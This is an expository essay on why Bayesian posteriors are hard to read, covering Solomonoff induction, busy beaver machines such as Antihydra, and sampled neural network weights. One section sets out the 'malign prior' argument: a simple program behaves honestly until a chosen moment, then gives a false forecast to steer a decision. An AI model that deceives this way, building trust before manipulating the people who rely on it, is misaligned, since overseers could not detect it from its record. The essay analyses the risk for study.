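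One entry can also contain a whole learner. Troiani and Murfet construct a single program that behaves like a Bayesian statistical model with adjustable parameters. It draws the parameters at random, with increasing precision as it runs, and prints data generated from them. The probability it gives to any data stays within a factor of e^(π²/6), about 5.2, of the model's own. If this program had nearly all the posterior probability, the log would show little uncertainty about which program to use, but there could still be uncertainty within that entry about which parameter values fit the data.

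### How good the forecasts are

What the posterior conveys best is its forecasts, and they come with a guarantee. Suppose a hypothesis ν has prior weight w. Since M(x) is a sum that includes the term w × ν(x), and no term is negative,

M(x) ≥ w × ν(x).

This property is known as dominance. Taking minus the base-2 logarithm of both sides turns the probabilities into total surprise:

learner's total surprise ≤ ν's total surprise + log₂(1/w).

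If w is 2^−K, the last term is K bits. Sterkenburg stresses that the bound holds on every individual sequence, because the proof assumes nothing about where the data come from. The coin learner from earlier also satisfies it. Its total surprise over five tosses was about 6.5 bits, compared with 5 bits for the fair-coin hypothesis. The gap of about 1.5 bits is just under the limit for a hypothesis with a prior of one third, which is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits.

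Suppose the data come from a computable source, which may be random. The learner's total expected excess log loss is then at most the complexity of the source. This excess is the learner's extra surprise compared with a predictor that knew the source from the start. If the shortest description of the source has 1,000 bits, the expected excess is at most 1,000 bits over the whole infinite future, so over the first million observations it averages at most a thousandth of a bit per observation. Lang uses dominance in the same way to show that the total error still to come shrinks towards zero as the history grows.

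This is a remarkable guarantee for a learner that starts out knowing nothing about its subject. It makes no use of what any program contains, so someone who trusted the bound could rely on the forecasts for years without knowing whether the leading program described planets, prices or the weather. But the bound limits only the total loss, and the losses can occur at any time, so it doesn't show that any particular forecast is reliable.

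### An infinite log that nobody can compute

No algorithm can compute the posterior. A lesser problem is that the log has infinitely many entries at every step, since infinitely many programs fit any finite data. This might not matter much, because a reader could ask for only the top hundred.

No computable predictor can have Solomonoff's guarantee. The philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument in 1963 that shows why, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by computing the predictor's forecast at each step and choosing a bit to which it gave a probability of one half or less. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step, so its total loss grows without limit. But the sequence is computable, because this procedure generates it. The program for the sequence predicts it with no loss, so a learner with Solomonoff's guarantee could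 lose only a fixed number of bits in total.

An algorithm can approach M(x) from below. It runs all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and adds 2^−length whenever one of them prints x. The running total rises towards M(x), but no one can tell in general how close it is, because a short program that has printed nothing yet might still print x later, which could also change the ranking. This problem is serious in practice even among tiny programs, since some of them, called busy beavers, run for an enormous time before they stop.

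Limiting the learner to programs of at most N bits and T steps makes the log finite and computable. The dominance argument still works, but only relative to programs within those limits. The log is still very large, since there are about 10^30 bit strings of length 100.

### Questions that no general test can answer

Even if someone obtained the leading programs, Rice's theorem, a basic result in computability theory, rules out a general method for answering structural questions, such as how probable it is that the sequence eventually repeats. If some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

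The proof uses the earlier point that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it finishes. Suppose we had a test that could decide whether any given program ever prints tails. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P with its output suppressed, then prints tails. The new program prints tails exactly when P finishes, so applying the test to it would show whether P finishes. No procedure can do that for every P, so the test can't exist.

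The same trick works for other properties. After running P, the new program imitates some program that has the property in question. If P never finishes, the new program prints nothing. (When printing nothing already counts as having the property, the proof uses the opposite property instead.)

A reader of the time-series posterior avoided this problem by looking for PER, whose meaning is fixed. Searching a Turing machine program for a string of bits is just as easy, but the same string can have different effects in different programs. The reader wants to know what the program does, which is the kind of question Rice's theorem covers.

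Despite the theorem, programmers often prove facts about particular programs, and anyone with enough computing time can run a program for a million steps and see what it prints. But a structural query on this posterior needs an answer for every program with significant weight, and no method is guaranteed to provide all of those answers.

Duplicate hypotheses cause the same difficulty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives each hypothesis the total weight of all the entries that name it, but no algorithm can find all of those entries. Lang thinks this prevents any algorithm from even approximating his weights from below.

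A commenter on Lang's post suggests listing the hypotheses so that each appears exactly once. Such a list, called a Friedberg numbering, exists for computable functions, but the commenter calls its existence for these probabilistic hypotheses an unverified guess. Even if it exists, no algorithm could take an ordinary program and find its place in the list.

### Why the shortest programs look like noise

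In the deterministic log, the most probable entry is always the shortest program consistent with the data. That program is particularly hard to read because it is incompressible, even though a reader would naturally start with it.

To prove this, let p be the shortest program that prints some output, and suppose a shorter program q prints the text of p. Then the program "run q, then run whatever it prints" also produces the output. It is c bits longer than q, where c is the constant number of bits needed to encode the added instruction. Since no program shorter than p produces the output, q must have at least length(p) − c bits. So no description of p can be more than c bits shorter than p.

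The text of a shortest program, even a long one, can't contain a repeated phrase, a consistent naming scheme, a standard layout or any other regularity that would let a compressor shorten it by more than c bits. Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025) says that a maximally compressed object looks like noise. Ordinary source code compresses well because it is repetitive, and that repetition helps people read it.

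If p is not much longer than c, the proof establishes almost nothing about it. A short program that prints zeros forever can be clear to anyone who knows the language. A compact formula in physics is also hard to shorten, yet physicists read it easily after years of training. An incompressible program lacks the redundancy that readers depend on, but that doesn't prove that no reader could understand the program.

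The posterior also includes commented versions of the program, but adding any given comment lowers the prior weight. A comment of 20 characters at 8 bits each takes 160 bits, so the program with that comment has at most 2^−160 times the weight of the bare program. A false comment of the same length gives the program the same weight as a true one, because the machine skips both.

There are 2^160 possible comments of 160 bits. If marking a comment and giving its length takes 10 more bits, the programs padded with such comments together have 2^−10, or about a thousandth, of the bare program's weight. But nearly all of those comments are random text. Even if a trillion of them were accurate descriptions in English, they would be about one in 2^120 of the total, so a reader who drew commented programs from the posterior would effectively never see one.

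### Changing the universal machine

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Suppose machine B can run any program written for machine A after reading a 1,000-bit interpreter, and vice versa. Then the shortest descriptions of a hypothesis on the two machines differ in length by at most 1,000 bits, and its weight 2^−K differs by a factor of at most 2^1,000. This bound is the same for every hypothesis and any amount of data, but it is large, about 10^301.

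Suppose a coin lands heads ten times, and consider two programs, "always heads" and "ten heads, then always tails". On a machine with ordinary instructions, "always heads" is shorter and therefore more probable. Someone could design a machine with a built-in instruction for the other pattern, which would make that program shorter and more probable instead. Both programs fit the data equally well, so the odds between them depend only on the choice of machine. A reader who doesn't know which machine the learner used cannot tell whether a program ranks highly because of the coin or because of the machine.

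Lang's own weights are even more fragile, because they can change by more than any constant factor. For example, a machine might accept a hypothesis's description only if the program gives it twice in a row. That roughly doubles the length of each description and squares its weight, so 2^−100 becomes about 2^−200.

The forecasts are less sensitive to the choice of machine. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the machine is the only adjustable part of M and that the learner succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that learners using different machines converge as data accumulate, but the computable approximations that someone could run do not always converge, so this defence doesn't hold in practice. Averaging over machines doesn't remove the choice. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*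 (2026) defines such an average, but someone still has to choose the weights, and the result is equivalent to ordinary Solomonoff induction on some single machine.

Someone could try to make readable programs short by choosing a different machine. A machine with the five time-series parts built in would make LIN + PER much shorter. But the shortest programs for a machine may still be written mostly in another language. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, imagines a version of the programming language Python in which the programmer must type every letter ten times in a row unless it is inside quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so the shortest way to write almost any program in this version is to type exec with each letter repeated and then put ordinary Python inside quotation marks.

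The same can happen on a machine designed for readability. If describing the data with the readable parts takes a long program, the most probable program may be an interpreter for another language followed by text in that language. The machine's design gives readable programs an advantage of only a fixed number of bits, which the other language can outweigh if it shortens the description of the data enough.

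### Finding what the parts refer to

A reader who understood how the leading program works would still have to find out what its parts stand for. Interpreting one time-series program makes the next easier to interpret because they share parts, but two Turing machine programs may have no parts in common.

Suppose the data are the positions of lights in the night sky. One program might store each planet's path as circles moving on circles around the Earth. Another might store masses and velocities and compute the paths from gravity. After months of work, a reader might establish that a certain block of bits in the first program holds the radius of Mars's largest circle. Then a more precise observation eliminates that program, and the second becomes the most probable. It has no such circle, and its number for the mass of Jupiter has no counterpart in the first program. The log shows the first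 program's probability falling to zero and the second's rising. The reader has to work out from scratch what the second program's bits refer to, although the forecasts may have changed by only a fraction of a degree.

Lang notes that a hypothesis about our observations has to describe both the universe and where the observer is in time and space. To interpret a program that describes a whole world, a reader would therefore also have to find the part that locates the observer before connecting anything else in the program to something familiar. One could instead look for information that all the leading programs share, on the theory that a real object such as Mars should show up in any good model. That may well be the best approach, but it requires a way to match parts of one program with parts of another, which the posterior doesn't supply.

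### Programs that agree on all the data so far

Suppose a coin has alternated for a thousand tosses. The posterior still includes a program that alternates forever and one that alternates for a million tosses and then prints heads forever. Writing the number one million takes up to 20 more bits, so the second program might have about a millionth of the weight of the first. Both programs predict the same first million tosses, so the odds between them will not change before toss 1,000,001. The difference in weight comes only from the programs' lengths, and the tosses so far give no evidence about which program is right.

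The alternating coin is harmless because the program that fails later is also longer. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that this may not always be so, and Xu sets out his argument in full. The prior ignores how long a program takes to run, so a short program can simulate an entire universe without penalty. Xu estimates that the rules of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off, would take about 16 bytes together with a starting pattern and a way to read output from one cell. Xu suggests a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for universes in which intelligent life could evolve.

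The inhabitants of such a universe might work out that someone elsewhere is using Solomonoff induction to make decisions. If they could control the cell that the program reads, they could make the program print correct forecasts of that person's observations for a long time. Just before an important decision, they could make it print a false forecast to steer the decision towards something they wanted. Christiano and Xu conclude that the prior is "malign", meaning that such programs could have enough weight to influence its forecasts.

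Xu argues that a program that predicts honestly and then cheats need not be longer than one that only predicts honestly, because the cheating isn't written into the program. The program contains a grid, a rule and a cell to read, and the plan to cheat develops among the simulation's inhabitants as it runs.

Until the false forecast, the program would have a perfect record in the log, and its odds against any surviving honest program would never have changed. A reader of the posterior who opened the program might find a few hundred bits of simple rules and understand every rule. But the dangerous behaviour would appear only after an immense amount of computation, and Rice's theorem means that no general test could find it in advance.

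The loss bound limits this kind of manipulation but doesn't prevent it. If programs that cheat together have 90% of the weight and give the true outcome zero probability, the learner gives it 10% and incurs a loss of 3.3 bits. The cheating programs' weight then falls to zero permanently. If new programs replaced them each time, a bound of 1,000 bits would still allow about 300 such events, and the inhabitants would need only one at the right moment.

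It is unclear whether the programs would have enough weight. Wyeth (2025) lists what the argument requires in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The simulating universe must be simple, and life must evolve there fairly early, because a pointer to a very late moment may take many bits. Its inhabitants must care about influencing other universes and have enough computing power to simulate them, and they may have to coordinate with rivals in other universes who are trying to do the same. The world they want to influence must also be computable and contain something that can reason about them. Wyeth argues that even then, their hypothesis starts with no great advantage and loses probability whenever an important moment passes without interference.

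Wyeth now accepts one step he used to reject. The learner's prior doesn't assume that its data come from a predictor inside the world, so a program that models the data's true source needs bits to specify that predictor among all the places data could come from. If simulators care only about decision-makers, their program doesn't need bits for much of that information. Wyeth can't find an obvious logical flaw in the argument, but guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

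His list makes the full scenario look unlikely, although nobody has calculated the weights on either side, and nobody could compute them exactly. Even if the scenario is unlikely, if the posterior contains a simple program that behaves well until some chosen date, a reader can't identify it from its record or its length.

### Must a powerful predictor be complex?

Solomonoff's learner has a short definition, but nobody can run it. Legg (2006) proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that no short program that can be run predicts almost as well, if "almost as well" means learning to predict every sequence up to a high level of complexity.

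In Legg's setting, a predictor is a program that guesses the next bit outright. It learns a sequence if, after some point, all its guesses are correct. Legg proves that any predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to n has a complexity of at least n minus a constant.

The proof resembles Putnam's. For any predictor p, we can build a sequence whose next bit is always the opposite of p's prediction. A program consisting of p plus a few instructions generates this sequence, so the sequence's complexity is at most p's complexity plus a constant c. If p's complexity were less than n − c, the sequence's complexity would be below n and p would have to learn it, which contradicts the fact that p gets every bit wrong.

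Legg also shows that a predictor's complexity does not need to be much greater than n. His predictor stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To forecast the next bit, it runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed enough output, then copies the next bit from one that matches the data so far. Eventually only programs that print forever print enough, and the predictor stops making mistakes. Storing h takes about n bits, and the rest of the predictor can be described in a paragraph. No general procedure can calculate h, because it would have to determine which programs print forever.

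In *Glass box learners want to be black box*, Wyeth uses Legg's theorem to argue against the hope that an elegant, well-commented program could be both highly intelligent and easy to understand. He thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. His example is the transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Its training algorithm is fairly simple but produces a highly complicated object, which then does the learning people care about when it picks up patterns from a user's text. Wyeth labels the post as intuitive speculation, and he offers several reasons besides the theorem, including that compressed objects look like noise.

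The theorem supports a narrower conclusion because it applies only to predictors that must succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity, including sequences built to defeat them. Legg shows that a very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, if a sequence starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros, a predictor that always guesses 0 will eventually get every bit right. He also proves that some individual sequences do require complex predictors, but his theorem doesn't establish whether the world resembles those sequences.

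A complex predictor may also still be readable. Kolmogorov complexity measures how many bits a description needs, however they are arranged. A large encyclopedia has high complexity and nobody can hold all of it in mind, but a reader can find one article and understand it without the rest. A powerful predictor might be organized the same way, with parts that people can study separately. Legg's own construction is only partly readable. Its mechanism is easy to explain and all its complexity is in one number, but knowing the mechanism doesn't tell anyone what the predictor will forecast.

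The encyclopedia reply is correct about the theorem, but Solomonoff's prior does not favour programs organized like an encyclopedia. Headings, cross-references and an index take extra bits, so when forecasts are the same, the prior gives more weight to programs that leave them out. Getting well-organized programs would require a different prior, or someone to reorganize each program after the learner found it.

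## Turing machines with five and six states

Solomonoff's posterior is hard to read partly because it covers infinitely many programs, some of them enormous. Turing machines with a few states avoid both problems, since each one fits in a small table and a computer can list them all. Researchers have determined whether each five-state machine ever halts when it starts from a blank tape, and are now working on the six-state machines.

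### Running a two-state machine

A Turing machine works on an endless row of cells, called the tape, and each cell holds a 0 or a 1. The machine has a head positioned at one cell and is always in one of a few states, labelled A, B and so on. At each step it looks up its state and the symbol under the head in a table. The entry 1RB, for example, means "write 1, move right and switch to state B". This table defines a machine with two states:

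| State | Cell holds 0 | Cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1RB | 1LB |
| B | 1LA | halt |

The machine starts in state A on a tape of zeros. The last column below shows the four cells it visits, with the starting cell third from the left.

| Step | State | Symbol read | Entry | Cells afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1RB | 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 1LA | 0 0 1 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1LB | 0 0 1 1 |
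| 4 | B | 0 | 1LA | 0 1 1 1 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 1RB | 1 1 1 1 |
| 6 | B | 1 | halt | 1 1 1 1 |

A two-state Turing machine that halts from a blank tape does so within six steps. Anyone can trace its run with a pencil in a couple of minutes and then know everything the machine does from a blank tape. The longest halting run for a given number of states is called the busy beaver value, and the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the search for these records in 1962. The value is 21 for three states and 107 for four.

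### How many tables there are

Each entry in a five-state machine's table is either empty, which halts the machine, or specifies one of two symbols to write, one of two directions to move and one of five next states. That makes 21 options for each of ten entries, so there are 21^10, or 16,679,880,978,201, tables, and specifying one takes about 44 bits. A six-state table has 25 options for each of 12 entries, so there are about 6 × 10^16 tables, and specifying one takes about 56 bits.

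These figures are the lengths of the tables alone. A program for a universal machine would also have to encode the fact that a five-state table follows.

Most of the 17 trillion tables are duplicates or can never halt. Changing an entry that a machine never uses makes no difference, and neither does swapping the names of states C and D. In *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) avoid this repetition by starting with an empty table and running it until it needs a missing entry. They then make one copy for each way of filling in that entry and run each copy the same way. This leaves 181,385,789 machines, about one for every 92,000 tables.

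### Deciding every five-state machine

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To prove that this was the record, someone had to show that every five-state machine still running after that many steps would run forever. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for such questions, but it doesn't prevent people from answering them for each machine on a finite list.

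An online collaboration, bbchallenge, began work on the list in 2022. In spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, software that checks every step of a proof. Blanchard and colleagues wrote it up the following year. Their approximate breakdown of how the proof decides the machines is as follows:

| Procedure | Machines decided |
|---|---|
| Running the machine briefly and looking for a loop | 175,373,810 |
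| Closed sets built from short tape patterns | 6,005,142 |
| Three more powerful procedures | 6,617 |
| Running the machine for up to 47,176,870 steps | 183 |
| Reduction to a machine already decided | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

The loop procedure lists the state and symbol at each step and looks for a stretch that occurs twice in a row. If the head starts both occurrences at the same cell, the machine will repeat the stretch forever. If it starts both at the edge of the tape visited so far, the machine will also repeat the stretch forever, moving further along the tape each time.

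A closed set is a collection of situations, each consisting of a tape, a head position and a state. It must include the starting situation and the situation that follows each of its members, and it must not include one in which the machine halts. The machine can never leave such a set, so it never halts. The set can be far larger than the set of situations the machine reaches. For a machine that halts only when it reads a 0 in state E, it is enough to show that the machine always reads a 1 in state E. This proves that the machine runs forever, but it doesn't explain what the machine does.

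Most five-state machines are easy to predict, so busy beavers, which are extreme cases by definition, may reveal little about ordinary small machines. In the table, the first two procedures decide all but 6,837 machines, or about one in 26,500. The loop procedure alone decides 97%, and a reader can learn the whole future of those machines because they either halt early or repeat a pattern.

However, a learner's posterior favours machines that fit the data, so it is not a random sample of machines. If the data are complicated, the machines that halt early or repeat a simple pattern are ruled out first. The 13 machines that needed individual proofs show what might remain. One of them, Skelet #1, behaves chaotically for about 5.4 × 10^51 steps and then settles into a loop more than eight billion steps long. Contributors found the loop with accelerated simulation and detailed analysis, because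 nobody could have reached it by running the machine step by step.

Skelet #10 keeps two counters, one at each end of the tape, and would halt if they ever got out of sync. Each counter represents a whole number as a sum of Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on), so 17, which is 13 + 3 + 1, is written as 100101. The tape is easy to follow once a reader knows this, but the ten entries contain no reference to Fibonacci numbers. Skelet #17 was the last to be solved, and its Coq proof is almost 7,000 lines long.

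### What the proof covers

The Coq proof generates the list of machines, proves the procedures correct, runs them, and includes the 13 individual proofs. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions. Blanchard and colleagues also published the full list, with each machine's verdict and the procedure that decided it. Like a posterior log, this list is complete in one respect but gives little information in others. A reader can look up whether any five-state machine halts, but not what it does as it runs.

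The theorem also covers only a blank tape. Marxen and Buntrock's machine has just ten entries and its run from a blank tape is known exactly, but according to *An Automated Approach to the Collatz Conjecture* (2021), it was unknown whether the machine halts from every starting tape. The machine carries out a calculation like the one in the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Nobody has proved the conjecture. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), a historical survey, finds that for nearly every record machine it analyses, whether the machine halts from other tapes depends on an open problem of this kind.

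### Antihydra

With six states, problems of this kind appear even on a blank tape. In June 2024 mxdys reported the erratic behaviour of a machine now called Antihydra, and another contributor, Racheline, soon found the rules behind it. This is its table, with the states across the top:

| Cell holds | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1RB | 0LC | 1LD | 1LA | 1LF | halt |
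| 1 | 1RA | 1LE | 1LC | 0LB | 1RE | 0RA |

BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* proves that the machine keeps returning to a tape with a block of a ones, a single zero and a block of b ones. It first does so after 11 steps, with a = 0 and b = 4. From then on, it follows three rules:

- If b is even, a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
- If b is odd and a is above zero, a goes down by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2.
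- If b is odd and a is zero, the machine halts.

The first few pairs (a, b) are (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23) and (5, 36). Antihydra therefore halts only if at some point b has been odd more than twice as often as it has been even. The wiki also gives a few lines of Python that follow equivalent rules, which a programmer could understand almost at once. The table is just as short but gives little hint of any arithmetic, so even a tiny program can need translating before a person can read it.

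The rules fully describe the mechanism, but nobody knows whether Antihydra ever halts. The question was still on the wiki's list of unsolved problems in late October 2026. Contributors have applied the rules 2^38 times (about 275 billion), and by then the value of a was above 2^37.

There is a good argument that the machine will run forever. Suppose b were odd or even at random, with equal probability, and let p be the chance that a ever falls one below its current value. Half the time a falls immediately, and half the time it rises by 2 and then has to fall three times, so p = 1/2 + p³/2. The solutions between 0 and 1 are 1 and about 0.618, and p must be the smaller one because a rises on average. The machine would halt only if a fell by more than 2^37 overall. The chance of that is less than 0.618^(2^37), which as a decimal starts with more than 28 billion zeros.

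But the rules determine every value of b, so b isn't random. Blanchard and colleagues warn that a poor probabilistic model can predict with certainty that a machine will halt, even when there is a proof that it won't. The argument is strong evidence that Antihydra never halts, but not a proof.

The uncertainty matters for questions about the whole future, such as whether a hypothesis will ever make a certain prediction. It doesn't affect forecasts of the next few steps, which anyone can compute. The program described earlier that searches for a counterexample to a conjecture raises the same difficulty, but a person would have to write it for that purpose, whereas Antihydra turned up in a list of all six-state machines.

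Blanchard and colleagues put the number of six-state machines to decide at about 33 billion, after removing duplicates. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* counted 1,303 that remained undecided on 30 October 2026, or 608 after grouping equivalent ones. The 1,303 are about one in 25 million of the total, but they include several problems that mathematicians may not solve for a long time. Larger machines can be even harder to decide. A known 25-state machine halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is false. The standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, cannot settle whether a particular 748-state machine halts.

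Finding rules like Antihydra's used to require a person to study each machine. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that automates much of this work. The system runs a machine, compresses the tape into blocks of repeated symbols, and has a language model guess rules for how the blocks change. It tests the guesses in simulation, then proves them in Lean, another proof assistant. Among 1,094 undecided six-state machines, it identified 50 that seemed to follow Collatz-like rules, and it proved exact rules for 11 that had no previous analysis. People can now understand how these 11 machines behave, but they still do not know whether the machines ever halt.

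### A distribution over what small machines print

In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012), Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues estimated a small-scale version of Solomonoff's universal prior by counting how often five-state machines print each string. They had 22^10 tables to cover, because their machines also write a 0 or a 1 as they halt. They used symmetry to avoid running most of them, skipped some that clearly never halt, and stopped any still running after 500 steps. The computation took 18 days on 25 processors.

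A machine's output is the contents of all the cells it visited. The machines printed 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits. Of the machines that halted, 17.5% printed 0 and 17.5% printed 1. Each of the four two-bit strings accounted for 10% of outputs, 000 for 2.4%, and 0000 for 0.4%. Among seven-bit strings, 0000000 and 1111111 were the most common, and 1110100 was one of the least common. Simple strings tended to be more frequent, as the theory predicts.

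These counts make it possible to compute an exact posterior over small programs. Suppose a learner gives all 22^10 tables equal prior probability, then learns that the machine started on a tape of zeros and printed a single 1. Any first step that doesn't halt moves the head to a second cell, so the machine must have written 1 and halted immediately. This fixes one entry and leaves the other nine free, so the posterior is uniform over 22^9 tables, or about 1.2 trillion, and has an entropy of 40 bits. Yet all of these machines do the same thing from a blank tape. Someone who drew 100 tables from this posterior would probably get 100 different ones, and would have to notice that nine entries in each never run.

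Soler-Toscano and colleagues kept only a count for each string. Their final file is 4.1 megabytes, while they estimate that recording each machine's output would have taken 1.28 terabytes, even after removing symmetric cases. A reader can look up how often machines print 0000, but not which machines print it, how they work or how long they run. Anyone with enough computing time can recover this information by running the machines again, which isn't possible with Solomonoff's posterior.

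The file also leaves out every machine that halts after step 500, including Marxen and Buntrock's, which runs for more than 47 million steps. The researchers fitted a curve to the running times and estimated the missing share of machines at about 6 × 10^−173. In their own test, 50 of 12.3 billion machines halted between steps 500 and 5,000, so this estimate is far too low. The missing share is still too small to make a practical difference to common strings. But the rarest strings in the file have frequencies of about one in a billion, so a few late machines could change their ranking.

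## A Bayesian neural network: thousands of sampled weight settings

Neural network weights vary continuously, so a computer cannot list every setting of them the way it can list every five-state Turing machine. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) collected a large sample of settings from the posterior for networks of practical size, using a method far too slow for ordinary use. Later samplers need much less computation, but the study describes in unusual detail what such a sample contains.

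The researchers sampled weights for two types of network. ResNet-20-FRN classifies small colour photographs into ten classes for the CIFAR-10 dataset and 100 for CIFAR-100. CNN-LSTM labels film reviews from the IMDB dataset as positive or negative. The record contains 720 weight settings for CIFAR-10, 120 for CIFAR-100 and 1,200 for IMDB. A standard ResNet-20 has 274,442 weights, according to *Paradox in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). The sampled version has different normalisation layers, so its total is probably close but not identical.

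### How the sampler moves

The method, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, treats a weight setting as the position of a particle on a landscape with one dimension per weight, where more probable settings lie lower. The sampler gives the particle a random push and follows its motion in small steps, using the slope of the landscape to update its velocity. At the end, it compares the particle's energy (its height plus its energy of motion) with the energy at the start. Exact motion would conserve energy, so any difference is an error caused by the finite steps. The sampler accepts the new setting with probability

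min(1, e^(starting energy − final energy))

and otherwise records the old setting again. Then it gives the particle another push. The particle travels a long way between recordings, so successive entries resemble each other less than they would if it wandered at random.

Computing the slope for each step requires a pass through all the training images. One recorded setting for CIFAR-10 took 70,248 steps, or about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU processors. Izmailov and colleagues ran three chains, which are independent runs from different random starts. They discarded the first 50 settings of each chain and kept the next 240. Altogether, this took as much computation as 60 million passes of ordinary training, compared with the 500 passes they used to train a single network.

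### Accuracy on clean and corrupted images

The table compares Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with four methods that need less computation. Mean-field variational inference fits a separate bell curve to each weight. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics samples weight settings, estimating the slope from small batches of images and never rejecting a step. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images altered in 16 ways, such as by adding noise, at five levels of intensity.

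| Method | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| One conventionally trained network | 83.4% | 71.0% |
| Ensemble of 50 trained networks | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 75.4% |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 89.3% | 78.8% |

Training on randomly altered copies of the images usually raises accuracy, but none of the methods used them because such copies have no clear meaning in a likelihood. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100 and IMDB. A forecaster is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. On CIFAR-10, the single trained network was badly overconfident. The other methods were slightly underconfident, and ensembles and variational inference were the best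 calibrated.

On corrupted images, averaging 720 networks did no better than using one conventionally trained network, and at high levels of corruption it did worse. This surprised Izmailov and colleagues, because people often recommend Bayesian networks for unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that each sampled network fits the training data less closely than a conventionally trained one, and that averaging makes up for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. They found the same pattern with a small network that reads handwritten digits. Under heavy noise, a conventionally trained network was right nearly 60% of the time and a single posterior sample only about 20%.

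The methods that need less computation did better on corrupted images, although their forecasts were further from those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The researchers conclude that an approximate method's success on such images "may be a sign of *poor* posterior approximation". A faithful posterior can therefore still give poor forecasts when the inputs differ from the training data.

### What the stored file contains

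The CIFAR-10 record is a table with 720 rows, one for each recorded setting, and about 274,000 columns, one for each weight. It holds about 198 million numbers, or 0.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. Anyone with the network's code can load a row and run it on a new photograph. Izmailov and colleagues published their samples, and *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) used them to check how closely methods that need less computation match the posterior.

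Some rows are probably exact repeats, because the sampler records the old setting again whenever it rejects a new one. In a short test with the same step size, the average acceptance probability was 72%. At that rate, about 200 of the 720 rows would repeat the previous row.

Each column's label gives the weight's position in the network, such as its layer and the two units it connects. With the code, these labels specify the mechanism completely, but a reader can't tell from them what any unit responds to. The labels also include nothing like the PER part of the time-series programs that a reader could search for. For example, a reader can't look up a column to find how probable it is that the network uses fur to recognise cats.

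Reducing the file to a mean and a variance for each weight would omit how the data constrain combinations of weights, which is why the networks classify photographs well. Izmailov and colleagues found that for most weights, the spread in the posterior was close to the spread in the prior, so looking at each weight separately would show little effect of the data.

For example, suppose 1,000 weights each have a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the learner finds out from the data that they add up to exactly 10. Each weight's mean moves only from 0 to 0.01, and its standard deviation falls only from 1 to √(1 − 1/1,000), or about 0.9995. A reader who saw only the 1,000 rows of means and variances would not guess that the learner knew the sum exactly.

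### Billions of settings for one function

Duplicate hypotheses make the table of means even less useful. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) defines a weight symmetry as a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. A layer of units that use the tanh function, an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, has two kinds:

- Units can swap places, as noted earlier, which gives m! possible orders.
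- Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the sign of every weight into a unit reverses its output. Reversing the sign of every weight out of it as well cancels the change. Each unit can be in either version, which gives 2^m combinations.

A layer of m tanh units therefore has m! × 2^m equivalent settings. For m = 10, that is 3,628,800 × 1,024, or about 3.7 billion. A network with two such layers of 64 units has about 5 × 10^216. These settings have the same likelihood because they compute the same function. They also have the same prior probability under the usual bell-curve prior centred on zero, which depends only on the sizes of the weights, so their posterior probabilities are equal too.

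A predictive distribution has to average the networks' outputs, not their weights. The smallest example is a network with one tanh unit and two weights, f(x) = a·tanh(bx). The settings (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both compute tanh(x). If each has a posterior probability of one half, the average of the weights is (0, 0), which gives f(x) = 0 for every input, though neither setting computes that function. Averaging the outputs gives tanh(x), which is correct.

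Adding variances to the table doesn't solve the problem. Both a and b have mean 0 and variance 1, but the table doesn't show that they always have the same sign. Someone who drew a and b separately, as 1 or −1 with equal probability, would get opposite signs half the time. Opposite signs give the function −tanh(x), which is wrong everywhere except at zero.

The same happens in any tanh layer with the usual prior. In the exact posterior, reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of one unit gives an equally probable setting, so each of those weights has a mean of exactly zero. Swapping two units also leaves the probability unchanged, so all units have identical rows in the table. A perfect sampler would therefore produce the least informative table. In practice, a sampler reaches only a few of these equivalent settings, so its means depend partly on where it started.

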